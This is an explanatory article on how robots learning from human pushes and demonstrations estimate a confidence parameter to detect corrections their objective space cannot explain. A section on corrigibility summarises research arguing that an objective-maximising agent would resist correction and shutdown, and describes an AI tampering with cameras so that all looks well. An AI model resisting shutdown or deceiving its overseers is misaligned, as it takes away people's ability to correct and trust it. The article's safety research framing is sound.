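# Treating human corrections as evidence about whether an agent's objective space is wrong

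## What does it mean for an agent's space of objectives to be wrong?

In reward learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a machine infers what people want from what they do. The evidence may be a demonstration, a choice between two options, or a correction. A correction is a human intervention that changes what the machine is doing, such as a push on a robot arm or a stop command. The machine starts with the set of objectives it can represent, its objective space (many papers call it the hypothesis space), and looks for the one that best fits the evidence. The search returns an answer even if nothing in the set is close to what the person wants.

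*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm working beside a person at a table. The arm comes too close to her, and she pushes it away. The robot measures its distance to the table but not to people. Her push also happens to change the arm's height, so the robot interprets the push as a correction to its height and travels closer to the table for the rest of the task. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes the same failure with a cup of coffee. A person pushes the arm sideways to keep the coffee away from a laptop, but the robot has no working measure of its distance to objects, so it attributes the push to something else.

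### Objectives as weighted sums of features

The robots in this work score a path by a handful of features. A feature is a measured aspect of behaviour, such as height above the table, that an objective can reward or penalise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use three for a robot that moves cups from a shelf to a table: the sum of its squared speeds, its distance from the table added up along the path, and a penalty that grows as the arm moves deeper into a zone around a laptop. Call these totals Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. An objective is a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and the cost of a path ξ is

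cost(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ), or θ·Φ(ξ) for short.

The robot plans the path with the lowest cost, so a large weight on distance from the table produces low paths, and a large weight on the laptop penalty produces detours.

The objective space is the set of all such lists of weights. Although it is infinite, no setting of these three weights can express a preference about the distance to somebody's body. That distance is a missing feature, meaning that the person cares about it but the robot has no feature for it. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues use the term "objective space misspecification" for cases where the person's true cost function lies far outside the set of cost functions the weights can produce.

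Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual method for finding the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from an objective to behaviour. The inverse problem starts with behaviour, normally a person's demonstration of a task, and asks which objective would have made that behaviour a good choice. In its classical form the method takes the demonstration to be optimal, which is a poor description of someone wrestling with a seven-jointed arm. Researchers therefore model the person as noisily rational: she picks better actions more often than worse ones, but she makes mistakes. The probability that she picks an action u is

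P(u) = exp(−β × cost(u)) / (the same expression summed over all the actions open to her).

β measures how closely her choices follow the cost. Suppose she has two possible pushes, with costs 1 and 2. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so each push has a probability of 50%. The probability of the lower-cost push rises to 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5, and it approaches 100% as β goes to infinity. For a physical correction, the cost combines the cost of the resulting path with a penalty on the force she exerts. The penalty reflects the assumption that people prefer not to push harder than they need to.

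### The fixed-confidence update rule

Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm yields like a spring and goes back to its planned path once the person lets go. In 2017 Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the robot should learn from the push instead, while the task is still under way. Their robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the force and treats the bent path as the one the person would have preferred. It adds up the features along both paths, shifts the weights by the difference, and replans:

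θ′ = θ − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_robot)

Here α sets the size of the step. Suppose a downward push lowers the total for distance from the table from 10 to 8, and α is 0.1. The weight on that distance goes up by 0.2, height becomes more expensive, and the next plan runs lower. (The 2017 paper has a plus sign in this place, because it counts rewards where Bobu and colleagues count costs.)

The rule follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, after some approximation. The probability of the corrected path under weights θ′ comes out as roughly exp(−θ′·(Φ_corrected − Φ_robot)), multiplied by an effort term that does not depend on the weights. Before the push, the robot's probabilities for the weights form a bell curve of variance α around the current estimate θ. The most probable new weights are then those that minimise

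θ′·(Φ_corrected − Φ_robot) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α,

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update. No β appears in it. The robot gives every correction the same credence, hence the name fixed-confidence rule. Bobu and colleagues later derived a more general rule, which reduces to this one when the robot puts the chance that a correction falls outside its objective space at exactly zero.

The older rule works well when the robot has a suitable set of features. Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, the learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact, and it came closer to the desired behaviour. In each task, though, the robot's objective had only two features, speed and the one participants were there to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues state that they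 take the relevant features as given, so their experiment tested learning inside a correct objective space.

The rule has no safeguard when a correction concerns something missing from Φ. When the woman at the table pushes the arm away, she mainly changes her distance from it, which Φ does not include. The only difference Φ captures is a side effect on height, and the rule multiplies it by α like any other difference. The result is unintended learning, a change to the robot's objective that the person did not mean to cause.

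Corrections can mislead a robot even when no feature is missing, because people are clumsy. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that someone who pushes a mug towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the learning rule then adjusts the weight on tilt too. They let each correction change the weight on only one feature, the one the person most likely had in mind. This helps with a sloppy push but not with a missing feature, since the robot still chooses among the features it has.

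### Doubt about which objective, and doubt about all of them

A more cautious robot would use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps a probability for every candidate objective instead of one best guess. Bobu and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem. The probabilities describe uncertainty about which objective in the space is correct, on the assumption that one of them is.

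A small calculation makes the gap visible. A robot has two candidate objectives, A and B, and no reason to favour either. Somebody corrects it. Under A the correction had a probability of 0.02, under B a probability of 0.005. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these likelihoods by the prior probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

A: 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 80%
B: 0.005 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 20%

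Rescaling makes A look well supported, at 80%, but it hides the fact that both objectives made the correction improbable. If we add a third option, "none of these", with the same prior as the others, and the correction had a probability of 0.1 under it, the three likelihoods sum to 0.125. The probabilities become 16% for A, 4% for B and 80% for none of these. A is still four times as probable as B, but the robot now has a reason to hold back, which the first calculation didn't give it.

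More evidence makes the first robot worse. If it receives two more corrections of the same kind and treats them as independent, its odds for A over B grow from 4:1 to 64:1. It is then more than 98% sure of A, even though each correction had a one-in-fifty chance under A.

In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. Under fairly general conditions, Bayesian inference then settles on the parameters whose predictions are closest to that process in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, but its stated uncertainty is no longer reliable. More data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally doesn't correct a bad model. Almost every model is misspecified by this strict standard, including any three-feature account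 of what a person wants in the kitchen. The looser wording of the 2020 paper is therefore more useful for robots, because what matters is whether any objective in the space comes close to what the person wants.

There may not even be a single closest member. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that in a two-member model like this one, chance can leave a Bayesian strongly convinced of one hypothesis over the other, even though both are equally wrong. Allowing every value between 20% and 80% fixes the problem for the coin, because that range includes the truth. It wouldn't help the robot at the table, whose weights already vary continuously, because no weighting of height and speed represents distance to a person.

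Bobu and colleagues don't object to giving the robot more features, but they doubt that doing so can ever make its objective space complete. A designer cannot foresee everything a household will care about. In their example, a user wants fragile things handled gently, but the robot has no feature for fragility. Rebuilding the space after each surprising correction may also produce one that fits the latest correction and little else.

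### Why "none of these" is hard to define

The 0.1 in the calculation was made up, and the result depended on it. Objective A gives every push a probability because the noisily rational model turns its costs into probabilities. "Something else" has no costs, so somebody has to supply its probabilities. If the figure had been 0.001, "something else" would have ended up with less than 4%. A probability of 0.02 is also not low in itself. If a person can push an arm in a thousand distinguishable ways, an objective that gave the observed push a 2% chance has explained it rather well.

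The British statisticians George Barnard and Dennis Lindley argued over this point in a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. Lindley would reserve a small probability ε for unstated hypotheses and reason as usual about the rest. Barnard replied that the rescaling would then depend on ε, which could be anything up to one, and that probabilities from different experiments would no longer be comparable. The robot example supports both men. Adding the third option left the ratio of A to B unchanged, as Lindley would expect, but the percentages varied with an arbitrary number, and a robot needs those percentages to decide whether to learn at all.

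In practice people choose a stand-in. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022), a work on combining forecasts, suggests a spread-out distribution that puts extra probability where the candidate models put little. Its weight grows as their predictions fail, so a large weight signals that the whole set is predicting badly. Bobu and colleagues model corrections outside the objective space with a bell curve around the features of the robot's current path. They combine it with an estimate of β for each correction, which drops when the push looks like an inefficient way to achieve any objective the robot knows about. Because of this estimate, they don't have to describe the missing objective.

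### Corrigibility and ontology mismatch

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and has no incentive to prevent them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that agents are not corrigible by default. An agent that maximises one objective will do worse by it if somebody replaces that objective, so the agent has a reason to resist. They did not think uncertainty about the objective would fix this. For example, an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Its objective space is misspecified, and it is uncertain only about which objective in that space is right. Uncertainty is more helpful in the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a robot that can disable its own off switch.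 The general problem remains hard. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues across a broad class of decision problems.

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts an agent uses to describe the world and those people use to state what they want. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) depicts human and machine concepts as overlapping sets, each with members the other lacks. A missing feature is a simple case, in which people have a concept that the agent lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a harder case, in which an AI system plans by predicting what cameras will show. Some of its plans tamper with the cameras so that all looks well, although people care about what actually happens in the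 room. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

The Berkeley method could in principle help with both problems because it gives a machine a measurable sign that its objective space is inadequate. The immediate use on a robot arm is modest, since the robot just learns less from a push it cannot explain. The larger question is whether the same sign could give a more capable agent a reason to accept correction and shutdown, and whether it could reveal mismatched concepts in systems whose features nobody specified.

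## How does a robot estimate whether a correction fits any objective it knows?

The robot can judge the fit from β, the number in the noisily rational model that measures how closely a person's choices follow a given cost function. Most reward-learning methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behaviour and treat a low estimate as evidence that none of the robot's objectives explains that behaviour. They adapted this approach from research on predicting where a person is about to walk, which is a simpler problem.

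### Confidence in a forecast

A drone crossing a room while someone walks through it needs to predict her path. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) gave a small quadcopter a simple model that assumes the walker has a goal in the room and takes the most direct route to it. The model adds the length of each possible step to the distance that would remain afterwards, and the noisily rational formula gives higher probabilities to steps with smaller totals.

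Suppose she is five metres from her goal and can step one metre forwards, backwards, left or right. The cost is 5 for a forward step, about 6.1 for a step to either side and 7 for a step back. With β at 10, a forward step is nearly certain and a step to the left has a probability of about 1 in 60,000. With β at 0.05, all four steps have probabilities between 24% and 26%. If she steps left, that one observation favours the low β by roughly 15,000 to one.

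β is usually called the rationality coefficient. But a person who steps left to avoid a coffee spill is behaving rationally, and the drone fails to predict the step because its model doesn't include the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore renamed β "model confidence" and had the drone estimate it during the flight. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. Between observations it shifts the probabilities slightly back towards equality, so older steps count for less and confidence can recover once the person is past the spill.

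The forecast averages over the values of β, weighted by their probabilities. When low values are the most probable, it spreads out over the floor. The planner rejects any path with more than a 1% estimated chance of a collision, so a wider forecast makes the drone leave more room, even though it has no information about the spill.

The same procedure works when the person's goal is unknown. The drone then keeps a joint belief, with one probability for each combination of goal and β. In one test scenario, people walked a triangle, first to two goals on the drone's list and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. During the last leg, the walk did not look like a direct path to any listed goal, and the forecast widened.

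Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the estimated β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When the model was complete, all three methods did about equally well. With the unmodelled spill, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its target sooner, while the drone came closer to the person under both fixed values. With the unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the estimating drone was several seconds faster. The comparison included no fixed value between these two extremes, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain over a well-chosen constant.

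Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, apply the argument to all moving agents, since any of them can move in a way to which the model gave too little probability. The main practical obstacle was speed, because full Bayesian inference has to go through every position the person could reach. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, report that earlier demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people. Their method instead uses many random samples, each with a goal and a β drawn from the joint belief. It simulates each sample forward independently, running them all in parallel on a graphics processor. It makes 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor.

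### One belief over objectives and confidence

A robot arm that learns from people has a harder problem than the drone. The drone moves separately from the pedestrian and only has to stay out of the way. A push on an arm moves the robot itself, and the robot has to work out what its own objective should be. It also has far more candidates to consider, because every list of weights θ is a possible objective, while the drone chose among a few spots on the floor.

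Bobu and colleagues keep the joint belief. The robot holds a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of weights and confidence, and each human input u changes it by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

P(u | θ, β) is the noisily rational formula using the cost that θ defines. The sign ∝ means the robot rescales the results so they add up to one.

A made-up case shows what the second variable does. A robot has two objectives, A and B, and four ways to carry a cup to the table.

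| Path | Cost under A | Cost under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose somebody demonstrates path 3 for a reason that neither objective captures. A robot with β fixed at 10 calculates that the path had a probability of about 0.0003 under A and 0.00005 under B. After rescaling, it is 88% sure of A. Now suppose the robot also considers β = 0, with the same prior probability as β = 10. At β = 0 all four paths are equally likely whatever the objective, so path 3 has a probability of 0.25 under both A and B. The two combinations of objective and β with β = 0 end up with almost 50% each, and those with β = 10 share less than 0.1%. The robot's belief in A is 50.03%, almost unchanged, and a second identical demonstration would leave it there.

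When an objective fits, the robot can still learn it despite the extra variable. If the person had demonstrated path 1, the robot would have assigned a probability of 67% to the combination of A and β = 10, and 83% to A in total.

In this scheme, a person acting at random represents every objective the robot lacks. This partly solves the problem of defining "none of these", because the noisily rational formula gives a probability at β = 0 and nobody has to invent one for the unknown objective. The probability is still somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the set of alternatives the robot compares. It was 0.25 for random behaviour only because the robot compared four paths.

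β is only meaningful if the weights have a fixed scale. The formula contains β and θ only as a product, so doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Without a fixed scale, a robot could describe the same behaviour as a strong preference followed carelessly or a weak one followed carefully, so a low β would not show that θ explained the input badly. Bobu and colleagues therefore require every θ to have unit norm, meaning that the squares of its weights add up to one. θ then represents only the relative importance of the features, and β represents the overall strength.

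With the scale fixed, the robot can compare β across objectives. For each θ, it finds the most probable β. If that value is below a threshold ε for every θ in the space, the robot raises a flag, because even its best objective makes the input look close to random. It could then stop to ask, for instance, or discard the input. Even without a flag, the belief protects the robot to some extent. If all the probability is at β = 0, the input doesn't change the robot's probabilities for the objectives, and a robot that minimizes expected cost will carry on as though nobody had intervened.

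### Inference from demonstrations

When somebody guides the arm through the whole task, the robot can do the calculation afterwards, without a tight time limit. The exact calculation is still infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible paths for every θ and β, and then a second sum over all values of θ and β. Bobu and colleagues approximate each sum by using a finite list of paths or values.

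Bobu and colleagues let the weight on each of the three features (speed, distance from the table, closeness to the laptop) be 0, 0.5 or 1. They drop the all-zero combination and scale the rest to unit norm. Some combinations then coincide, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which express the same priorities. Removing the duplicates leaves 19 weight vectors. They excluded negative weights to suit their features and planning software.

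Confidence can take nine values: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The belief is therefore a grid of 171 cells. Without other information, every cell starts with the same probability.

To build the list of paths, Bobu and colleagues draw random weight vectors of unit norm and use TrajOpt, a standard trajectory optimiser, to find the best path for each, until they have 1,500. The arm could follow any of these paths, and they trade off the features in different proportions. Bobu and colleagues concede that they have no theoretical justification for sampling this way and say only that it works well in practice. The choice matters because the robot judges a demonstration by comparing it with the sampled paths.

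Algorithm 1, as they call the procedure, then consists of two loops. For each demonstration x, and for each cell (θ, β) of the grid, the robot computes

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / (the same expression summed over the 1,500 sampled paths),

multiplies the cell's probability by the result, and rescales the grid. After the last demonstration the grid is the robot's belief.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with three demonstrations of moving a cup from a shelf to a table. In the first, the optimiser produced the best path for keeping the cup close to the table. The belief peaked at the correct weights, (0, 1, 0), and at the highest β. In the second, a person guided the real arm with the same aim. Her path was less exact, and the belief still peaked at the correct weights, but the peak was flatter and at a lower β. In the third, the optimiser produced a path for keeping the cup away from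 a person's body, which none of the three features measures. The belief spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

A robot has to tell the second and third cases apart. A clumsy person and a person with an unknown aim both lower β. In these examples, clumsiness lowered β moderately and left one objective ahead of the others, while the unknown aim lowered it to the bottom of the scale for every objective. Because the difference is one of degree, the threshold ε has no natural value. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated demonstrations like these.

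### Estimating β from a push

Corrections leave less time for inference because the arm is moving when somebody pushes it, and the robot should adjust its path while it is still carrying the cup. A grid over θ would be too slow, even with few features. Bobu and colleagues therefore split the joint inference into two steps. They first estimate β without reference to θ, then use that estimate to decide how far to change θ.

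Before either step, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as it does under the fixed-confidence rule:

corrected path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U is a list with one entry for each moment of the path. It contains the push u at the moment the person pushed and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given push bends the path, and the matrix A determines the shape of the bend. Losey and colleagues explain that if the robot measured changes to the path point by point, the corrected path would be the old one with a single point displaced, and the arm would have to jump there and back. A suitable A links each point to its neighbours. For example, if a path has five points with fixed ends and A penalises changes in velocity, a push that lowers the middle point by 1 cm also lowers the points on either side by half a centimetre. Bobu and colleagues used an A based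 on acceleration.

The robot adds up the features along the corrected path to get Φ_corrected, then estimates how efficiently the person's push produced those feature values. Bobu and colleagues assume that she first decided which values she wanted and then chose a push that would produce them. Given the penalty on effort, her push should be close to the gentlest one that produces those values.

This assumption removes θ from the calculation. The model gives a push the cost θ·Φ_corrected + λ|u|², where |u| is the strength of the push and λ is the price of effort. All the pushes that produce the same features share the same θ·Φ_corrected, whatever θ is, so the term cancels and only effort remains:

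P(u | Φ_corrected, β) = exp(−βλ|u|²) / (the same expression summed over all pushes that produce Φ_corrected)

The robot finds the gentlest push, u\*, by minimising |u|² under the condition that the deformed path has the features Φ_corrected. The solver that Bobu and colleagues used sometimes failed when it started from a poor guess, but they got reasonable answers by starting it from a push that violates the condition, such as a push of zero.

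The sum in the denominator is again intractable, and they approximate it by Laplace's method, which treats the cost as a smooth bowl around its lowest point, u\*. For k dimensions of pushing, the sum is then proportional to exp(−βλ|u\*|²) divided by β^(k/2). (On the arm, k is the number of joints at which a push can register as torque, seven in all.) Taking logarithms gives

log P = −βλ(|u|² − |u\*|²) + (k/2) log β + a constant.

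The first term penalises a high β in proportion to the effort the person wasted. The second rewards a high β, since a careful person's pushes concentrate around u\* and each of them is more probable. The two balance where the derivative with respect to β is zero:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

In their 2018 paper Bobu and colleagues gave the formula without λ, which amounts to setting it to one.

The woman at the table who pushes the arm away from her body shows why wasted effort is informative. If she had wanted only to lower the arm, a much gentler push straight down would have been enough. Even without a concept of her body, the robot can work out that if she cares about height, she wasted nearly all her effort, so β is low under that hypothesis.

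The estimate of β depends on how much effort the push wastes, not only on its direction. A push in the same direction at a tenth of the strength gets a β a hundred times as high if the features change in proportion. A perfectly efficient push makes the denominator zero and β infinite. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) avoids infinite values by using a prior that treats very high values of β as unlikely. This prior adds a positive constant to the wasted effort, which limits how high the estimate can go.

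Zurek and colleagues apply the formula to a person who steers a robot arm by remote control while the robot guesses her goal and helps. For each goal it knows, the robot adds the cost of her path so far to the cost of the best way to finish from there, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the beginning. β is k times the number of time steps, divided by twice this difference. The formula includes the number of steps because small errors add up over a longer path and would otherwise lower β.

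They also directly compared this estimate with an ordinary belief over goals. In simulation, the arm moved along the best path to a goal that was missing from the robot's list. Both listed goals fitted the movement badly, but one fitted less badly than the other, so its normalized probability quickly went to one. A robot that gave help in proportion to that probability would have taken full control from the person and headed for the wrong place. β stayed low enough for both listed goals to leave the person in full control.

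### From β to a probability

A value of β does not by itself settle whether to learn from a push. Nothing in the mathematics makes 5 high or 2 low, and people differ in how precisely they push. Bobu and colleagues therefore introduce a variable E, which is 1 if some objective in the robot's space explains the push and 0 if none does, and they use recorded pushes to find out which values of β go with each. (The 2018 paper calls the variable r, for relevance.)

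The researchers collected data by having 12 people push a seven-jointed JACO arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path, with learning switched off. Participants pushed once per run and were told to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. Because the researchers chose what each push should correct, they knew the right label for it. They could also reuse the same recording with different labels. A push to straighten the cup is explained if the robot has a feature for the cup's angle, but unexplained if the researchers remove that feature and recompute β for the remaining ones.

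They sorted the values of β by label and fitted a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to each group. The curves tell the robot how common a given β is among explained pushes and how common it is among unexplained ones. With equal prior probabilities for both labels, Bayes' rule gives

P(E = 1 | β) = (density of β among explained pushes) / (the sum of the densities in both groups).

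If a certain β is nine times as common among explained pushes, a push with that β has a 90% probability of being explained. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses a cruder method, a single cut-off. The robot learns as usual when β is above the cut-off and otherwise treats a feature as missing.

One push usually changes several features. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop, for example, also changes the arm's posture and the length of its path, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato note in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β separately for each feature, with separate calibration curves. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of features, and the robot can run the estimates in parallel. Ngui, McBeth and Amato still refer to the 2020 method as the way to judge how well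 the features a robot knows explain human feedback.

Another reason to keep the features apart is that if u\* had to reproduce the changes in all of them at once, then with enough features, only the person's actual push would qualify. Any push would then count as perfectly efficient, making β infinite.

### The scaled update

With a probability that the push is explained, the robot can revise its weights. Write ΔΦ for Φ_corrected − Φ_robot, the change in the features, and p for P(E = 1 | β). If the push is explained, the probability of the change depends on the weights and is roughly exp(−θ·ΔΦ), as under the fixed-confidence rule. If it is unexplained, the change is noise, and its probability comes from the bell curve around the robot's current features:

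(ν/π)^(k/2) × exp(−ν|ΔΦ|²)

A larger precision ν makes the curve narrower. The weights do not appear in this expression because a push unrelated to the robot's features carries no information about how to weight them.

The robot mixes the two expressions in the proportions p and 1 − p, multiplies by the same prior for the weights as the fixed-confidence rule, and looks for the new weights θ′ that make the product largest. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

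θ′ = θ − α × w × ΔΦ,

w = p exp(−θ′·ΔΦ) / [p exp(−θ′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)(ν/π)^(k/2) exp(−ν|ΔΦ|²)].

This is the fixed-confidence rule with an extra factor, w, which lies between zero and one. It can be read as the probability that the push is explained, after accounting for β and the size of the change in the features. If p is one, w is one and the robot learns at the full rate, and if p is zero, the weights don't change. Since θ′ appears on both sides, the robot has to solve for it numerically, for example with Newton's method.

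The robot then plans a new path with θ′ and follows it until the next push. Ideally this cycle would repeat 60 times a second, but the trajectory optimiser takes longer than that, and the robot ignores further force until the optimiser finishes. The person, who is usually still pushing, feels the arm change course and lets go.

### Two pushes compared

The following example uses k = 2, λ = 1 and a robot with one feature, height. A downward push of one unit lowers the total height along the path by one unit, and a sideways push does not change it. The weight on height starts at 0, with α = 1 and ν = π, which makes the factor in front of the bell curve equal to one. The example assumes a probability of 0.9 that the downward push is explained and 0.1 that the sideways push is. On a real robot, these probabilities would come from the calibration curves.

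| | Mostly downward push | Mostly sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways and downward parts | 0.2 and 1 | 1 and 0.3 |
| Squared strength, \|u\|² | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Gentlest push with the same effect, u\* | 1 straight down | 0.3 straight down |
| Its squared strength, \|u\*\|² | 1 | 0.09 |
| β | 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25 | 2 / (2 × 1) = 1 |
| Assumed probability of being explained | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Change in weight, fixed-confidence rule | 1.00 | 0.30 |
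| Change in weight, scaled update | about 1.0 | about 0.04 |

The two pushes are almost equally strong. The fixed-confidence rule ignores the sideways part of both and changes the weight in proportion to the drop in height, so the sideways push moves the weight by 0.30. The scaled update reduces this to 0.04, because w is only about 0.13. For the downward push, w is more than 0.99, so the two rules give nearly the same result.

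How well a push fits depends on which features the robot has. Suppose the robot also measured its sideways distance from a laptop, and that a sideways push of one unit changed this distance by one unit. The smallest push with the same effect on that feature would be one unit straight to the side. The person's push took only 0.09 more squared effort than that, which gives a β of about 11 for the laptop feature, while β for height would still be 1. The robot would then have good reason to learn about the laptop from the push and little reason to learn about height.

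### What people have to set by hand

The choice of λ, the weight on effort, does not affect P(E = 1 | β) as long as the robot uses the same λ in operation as in calibration. Doubling λ halves every β, but it halves the recorded values and the new ones alike, and the method depends only on the size of a β relative to the calibration data.

The precision ν has to be chosen more carefully. Bobu and colleagues show that if ν goes to zero or to infinity, the term for unexplained pushes vanishes and the robot goes back to learning at the full rate from every push. A very small ν makes the bell curve so wide that it gives little probability to any particular change, and a very large ν makes it so narrow that it gives little to any change that isn't close to zero. For the sideways push, if ν is 0.01 or 100 instead of π and the probability of being explained is still 0.1, the weight moves by about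 0.29, nearly as far as under the old rule.

Even a moderate ν does not suit pushes of every size. If the downward push in the example had only a 0.1 probability of being explained, the weight would still move by about 0.86. The bell curve makes a height change of one unit so improbable as noise that the low β has little effect. Bobu and colleagues recommend using the recorded pushes to choose ν, so that unexplained pushes barely change the weights and explained ones change them by a suitable amount. The calculation implies that the recordings should include strong pushes as well as gentle ones.

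The labelled pushes are the hardest requirement to meet. Somebody has to record people correcting the robot and know whether its features cover what each person wanted. The researchers knew this in the laboratory because they told people what to aim for. They also had to base the examples of unexplained pushes on features they could think of, such as distance from a person. The robot will later use the curves to recognise corrections about things nobody thought of, and the method assumes that these will look about as inefficient as the recorded ones. Bobu and colleagues list the lack of automatic calibration as a limitation, and they warn that without the recorded data, poor choices of λ and ν can seriously impair the method.

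## What did the experiments with people and a robot arm show?

Bobu and colleagues tested the confidence estimate on three groups of 12 people, who worked with a seven-jointed JACO arm carrying a cup. One group demonstrated whole tasks, another gave single pushes to an arm that did not learn from them, and the third corrected an arm that learned from the corrections. They published the results on pushes in 2018. Their 2020 paper repeats those results with the same statistics and adds the demonstrations, so the two papers are one set of evidence.

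### Demonstrations

Participants practised guiding the arm by hand, then moved a cup of coffee across a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. Bobu and colleagues told participants what to prioritise, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop. They kept the robot's three features (speed, table and laptop) the same throughout and computed its belief from individual demonstrations and from all 12 together.

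| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Individual demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Right objective with high β in 10 of 12 | Right objective, β about 1 |
| Avoid your own body | No | Low β for every objective in the example shown | Low β for every objective |
| Avoid your own body, from a different starting position | No, but distance from the laptop often changed with it | Some gave a high β for avoiding the laptop, others a low β for everything | Low β, with avoiding the laptop slightly ahead |
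| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear winner in the example shown | Right objective, fairly high β |

The laptop demonstrations went largely as predicted, but pooling them sharply lowered the estimate of β. One good demonstration gave a β of 100, the top of the scale, while all 12 together gave about 1. Two participants had passed too close to the laptop, and the calculation assumes a single β for everybody. Under the approximation the robot uses for pushes, a pooled estimate would be the harmonic mean of the individual ones, so a few low values would greatly reduce it. For example, ten demonstrations with a β of 100 and two with a β of 0.2 would give 1.2. The robot still assigned more probability to the right weights, because more demonstrations supported them. A threshold for β that suits one demonstration may therefore be wrong for a dozen pooled together.

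When participants protected their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every objective. Bobu and colleagues present the belief for one participant and for the whole group, but they don't say how many of the 12 individual demonstrations gave this result. They did give a count for the laptop, which was 10 out of 12.

With a different starting position, the robot misread some participants. Their paths kept the cup away from their bodies but also well away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took the shortest route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and in the example shown from this group, β stayed low throughout. Bobu and colleagues call the confident misreading a clear limitation, but note that the robot had at least found a workable way to do the task in that layout.

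The table demonstrations had the opposite problem. The robot had the right feature but could not identify a single objective from the one demonstration shown. The feature adds up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path drops to the tabletop at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural but was inefficient by this measure. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify the objective, but a household robot will rarely have a dozen demonstrations of the same task.

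### Single pushes

The single pushes came from the same recordings that Bobu and colleagues used for calibration. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the participant was trying to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. β also varied much more when the robot had the feature, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people pushed.

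This difference between averages is small compared with the spread. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variance a factor accounts for, is 9.91 / (9.91 + 521), or about 2%. If the two groups were the same size and their β values followed bell curves of equal width, a difference this small would let the best cut-off sort about 55% of pushes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The real figure could be much higher, because the values of β do not follow bell curves. A few very efficient pushes can produce enormous values, which inflate the variance without making the groups harder to tell apart.

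It would be useful to know the detection rate, the share of unexplained pushes that the robot recognises, and the false-alarm rate, the share of explained pushes that it wrongly discounts, but neither paper reports them. The sample is also less varied than the 521 degrees of freedom suggest, because the more than 500 values of β they imply came from only 12 people. Each recording presumably yielded several values, one for each feature and each set of features the researchers tried.

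The recordings also confirmed that unintended learning is a risk on a physical arm, since pushes about a missing feature noticeably changed the robot's other features.

### Corrections while the robot was learning

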